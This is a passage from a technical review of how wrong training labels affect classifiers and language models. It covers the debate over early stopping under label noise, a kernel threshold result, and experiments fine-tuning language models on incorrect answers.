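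Chandrupatla and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the context labels but left the test labels correct. With 20 examples in 500 dimensions and a signal strength of 6.7, accuracy on new tasks reached 100% when 20% of the context labels were flipped. They also report strong generalisation at 40%, and identify training accuracy as the measure that never reached 100%.

That claim needs a qualification because, as calculated earlier, wrong labels outnumber right ones about 13% of the time with 20 examples at this flip rate, and another 12% of contexts are tied. The signal directions are random, so a model can't detect when the majority is wrong, and no method can average more than about 81% accuracy. A score near 100% on new tasks would mean those tasks' contexts had fewer wrong labels than the training contexts. The researchers also tested commercial language models, but only with correct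 labels.

The results in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) are consistent with the theory of concentrated errors. In experiments on a model that classifies with the help of labelled examples, directing all the wrong labels at one rival class reduced accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than spreading them out. A simple model that added up the evidence for each class accounted for only about half of this difference. Deleting examples reduced accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the added evidence for a wrong class.

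### The dispute over early stopping

Stopping the multilayer perceptron at its best epoch would have avoided most of the damage from wrong labels. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for larger networks. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 2,800 cat images and 2,800 dog images from CIFAR-10, and 1,400 automobile images randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They measured the error on 2,000 new cat and dog images as the networks fitted the automobiles' labels.

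The networks had between about 1 and 100 trained parameters per image, and most trained for 1,500 epochs. Test error eventually rose in a two-layer convolutional network and in one with fixed random features. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting the label of every automobile image, and the error barely rose afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose as an empirical hypothesis that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping.

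Automobiles are a mild test, because a network could memorise their labels without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. The researchers repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 of the cats and dogs. Half of the random labels were right by chance, so about 10% of all the labels were wrong. The deeper networks with at least about ten parameters per image again reached their lowest average error after fitting the random labels. Some got visibly worse later, though less so than the shallow networks.

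The number of parameters can't fully explain why the deeper networks tolerate wrong labels. The multilayer perceptron had about 11 parameters per training image and lost 12 percentage points of accuracy at 20% noise. The convolutional network that Li and colleagues trained had about 96 per image, and its accuracy also fell when it trained for too long. Architecture, data and the share of wrong labels all differ between these studies, so comparing them doesn't isolate what protects the deeper networks.

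Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then looked for a model in which training to a perfect fit is provably the best choice. They studied kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with every training input. In high dimensions, the similarity function used for these comparisons consists mainly of a linear part, which learns the rule that the examples share, and a nonlinear part, which mostly compares each training example with itself and so can fit individual labels. The nonlinear part has much the same role as the noise vectors in the two-patch model.

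Let r be the square root of the linear part's strength divided by that of the nonlinear part. If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, early stopping helps exactly when

r > 1/√(π/(2(1 − 2p)²) − 1).

The right side is about 0.83 at p = 0.1 and 0.16 at p = 0.4, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The result divides kernels into three groups:

- **r above the threshold.** Test error falls and later rises, so stopping early is best.
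- **r below the threshold.** Test error falls until the end, but the nonlinear part is stronger than it should be, and another kernel would do better.
- **r at the threshold.** The final classifier fits every label and has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The threshold does not depend on the number of examples per dimension, but the benefit of stopping does. That benefit can be small. For one kernel, its plotted contours range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

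Theories of networks that learn their own features have reached the opposite conclusion. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite two of them, *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. In the settings these papers analyse, fitting noisy labels eventually harms generalisation.

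Both theories concern shallow networks, and the two-layer convolutional network did get worse late in training, so the theories don't contradict the results for deeper networks. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, the lasting harm also occurs only if noise from mislabelled training images recurs in the test images. The main CIFAR-10 experiment largely rules this out because its test set contains no automobiles. The kernel analysis shows that late harm is avoidable, but it assumes fixed features, so it can't explain how a deep network would learn suitable ones.

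Results on ImageNet give some reason for caution about the hypothesis. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, changed the loss so that it puts less weight on examples the network is unlikely to fit in the remaining training time. If the network gives a mislabelled image's observed label a probability of 2%, the image's usual loss weight is 0.98, but the modified weight can fall to about 0.05 near the end of training.

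Osband trained ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, for 30 epochs with 10% to 50% of the labels flipped. The new loss improved test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points at 10% noise and by 7.3 points at 50%. On MNIST with 30% noise, the probability that the ordinary network assigned to flipped labels fell early in training and then rose until the end. With the new loss, the final probability was about a third as high.

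This suggests that fitting wrong labels late in training can reduce accuracy even in a deep network. But the new loss also helped when no labels were flipped, and it may change the effective size of the last training steps. The experiment compares two losses over a fixed number of epochs, so it does not test whether the ordinary network would have done better if training had stopped early.

### Language models trained on wrong answers

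A wrong answer to a mathematical problem can take many forms, which affects how to measure a language model's preference for the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were either random or followed from a false rule applied consistently to all problems of the same type.

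Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of their combined probability. A model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against consistent ones. The share against consistent errors rose to 49.3% when the solutions had equal length.

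A consistent false rule has as many supporting examples as the true one, so this case resembles a flip rate of 1/2. Random errors share no rule and behave more like noise. The preference for correct solutions appeared only in the largest of the four models in this comparison. The three smaller models scored between 19% and 44% against random errors, partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training.

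Consistency alone does not determine the outcome. Another false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a derivation, received less probability than the correct solution at every model size. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov also made the wrong answer in the training text predictable from the problem. The correct answer's share then fell from about 55% to 43%. The wrong answers together had become more likely than the correct one, although the correct answer was still more likely than the particular wrong answer in the training text.

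Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so unlike training from scratch, it may start with a model that already gives the right answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. The data covered programming, finance, health and law, with 6,000 examples per run and three runs for each setting. Another language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field.

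Ouyang and colleagues put the turning point at 50% correct answers and found that performance reliably recovered above that level. Their description of the curves suggests an earlier change, because performance in finance, health and law rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct answers and then levelled off. Most of the recovery therefore happened while wrong answers were still the majority. They also describe the effect of 10–25% wrong answers inconsistently, as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another.

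*Shape of Thought* (2025) tested the effect of training on flawed reasoning as well as wrong final answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on worked solutions to mathematical problems. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the solutions with ones that contained invented formulas or false lemmas and ended in a wrong answer. They concluded that the model tolerated moderate error rates without losing much performance.

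The 50% mark in the GPT-4o study is where the model recovers, and the study did not measure a change of sign there. A drop in accuracy can mean that a model has become unreliable, or that it has learned a false rule and applies it consistently. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to train a model on wrong answers that follow a known rule and count how often it applies that rule to new questions. Rad and colleagues' experiment on noisy rewards came closer to showing a reversal in a language model.

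### Signal strength in real data

Researchers can choose how many labels to corrupt in a real dataset, but they can't read the signal strength or the noise level from photographs or text. Many combinations of the two can produce the same test score. In the running example of the one-step linear classifier, a signal strength of 5 with 100 examples gives the same error as a signal strength of 2.5 with 1,600 examples.

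These two cases differ in how much the signal resists wrong labels, since n·SNR² is about 0.06 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Tracking mislabelled examples during training therefore adds information missing from the test score. The perceptron's results at epoch 5 suggest that MNIST is above the resistance threshold, but this is only a rough indication because the threshold comes from a model with two classes and a single signal.

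Changing the amount of training data, as in the ViT and BERT experiments, doesn't isolate signal strength either, because it also changes the ratio d/n. Adding noise to images lowers the SNR, but the starting value is unknown.

Poor test accuracy is the hardest result to interpret because the signal may be too weak to learn, or the network may have learned it and then memorised labels that obscure it. Liu and Lu could distinguish these cases in modular addition because they knew what the correct rule looks like in a network's weights, but no comparable formula is available for telling cats from dogs.
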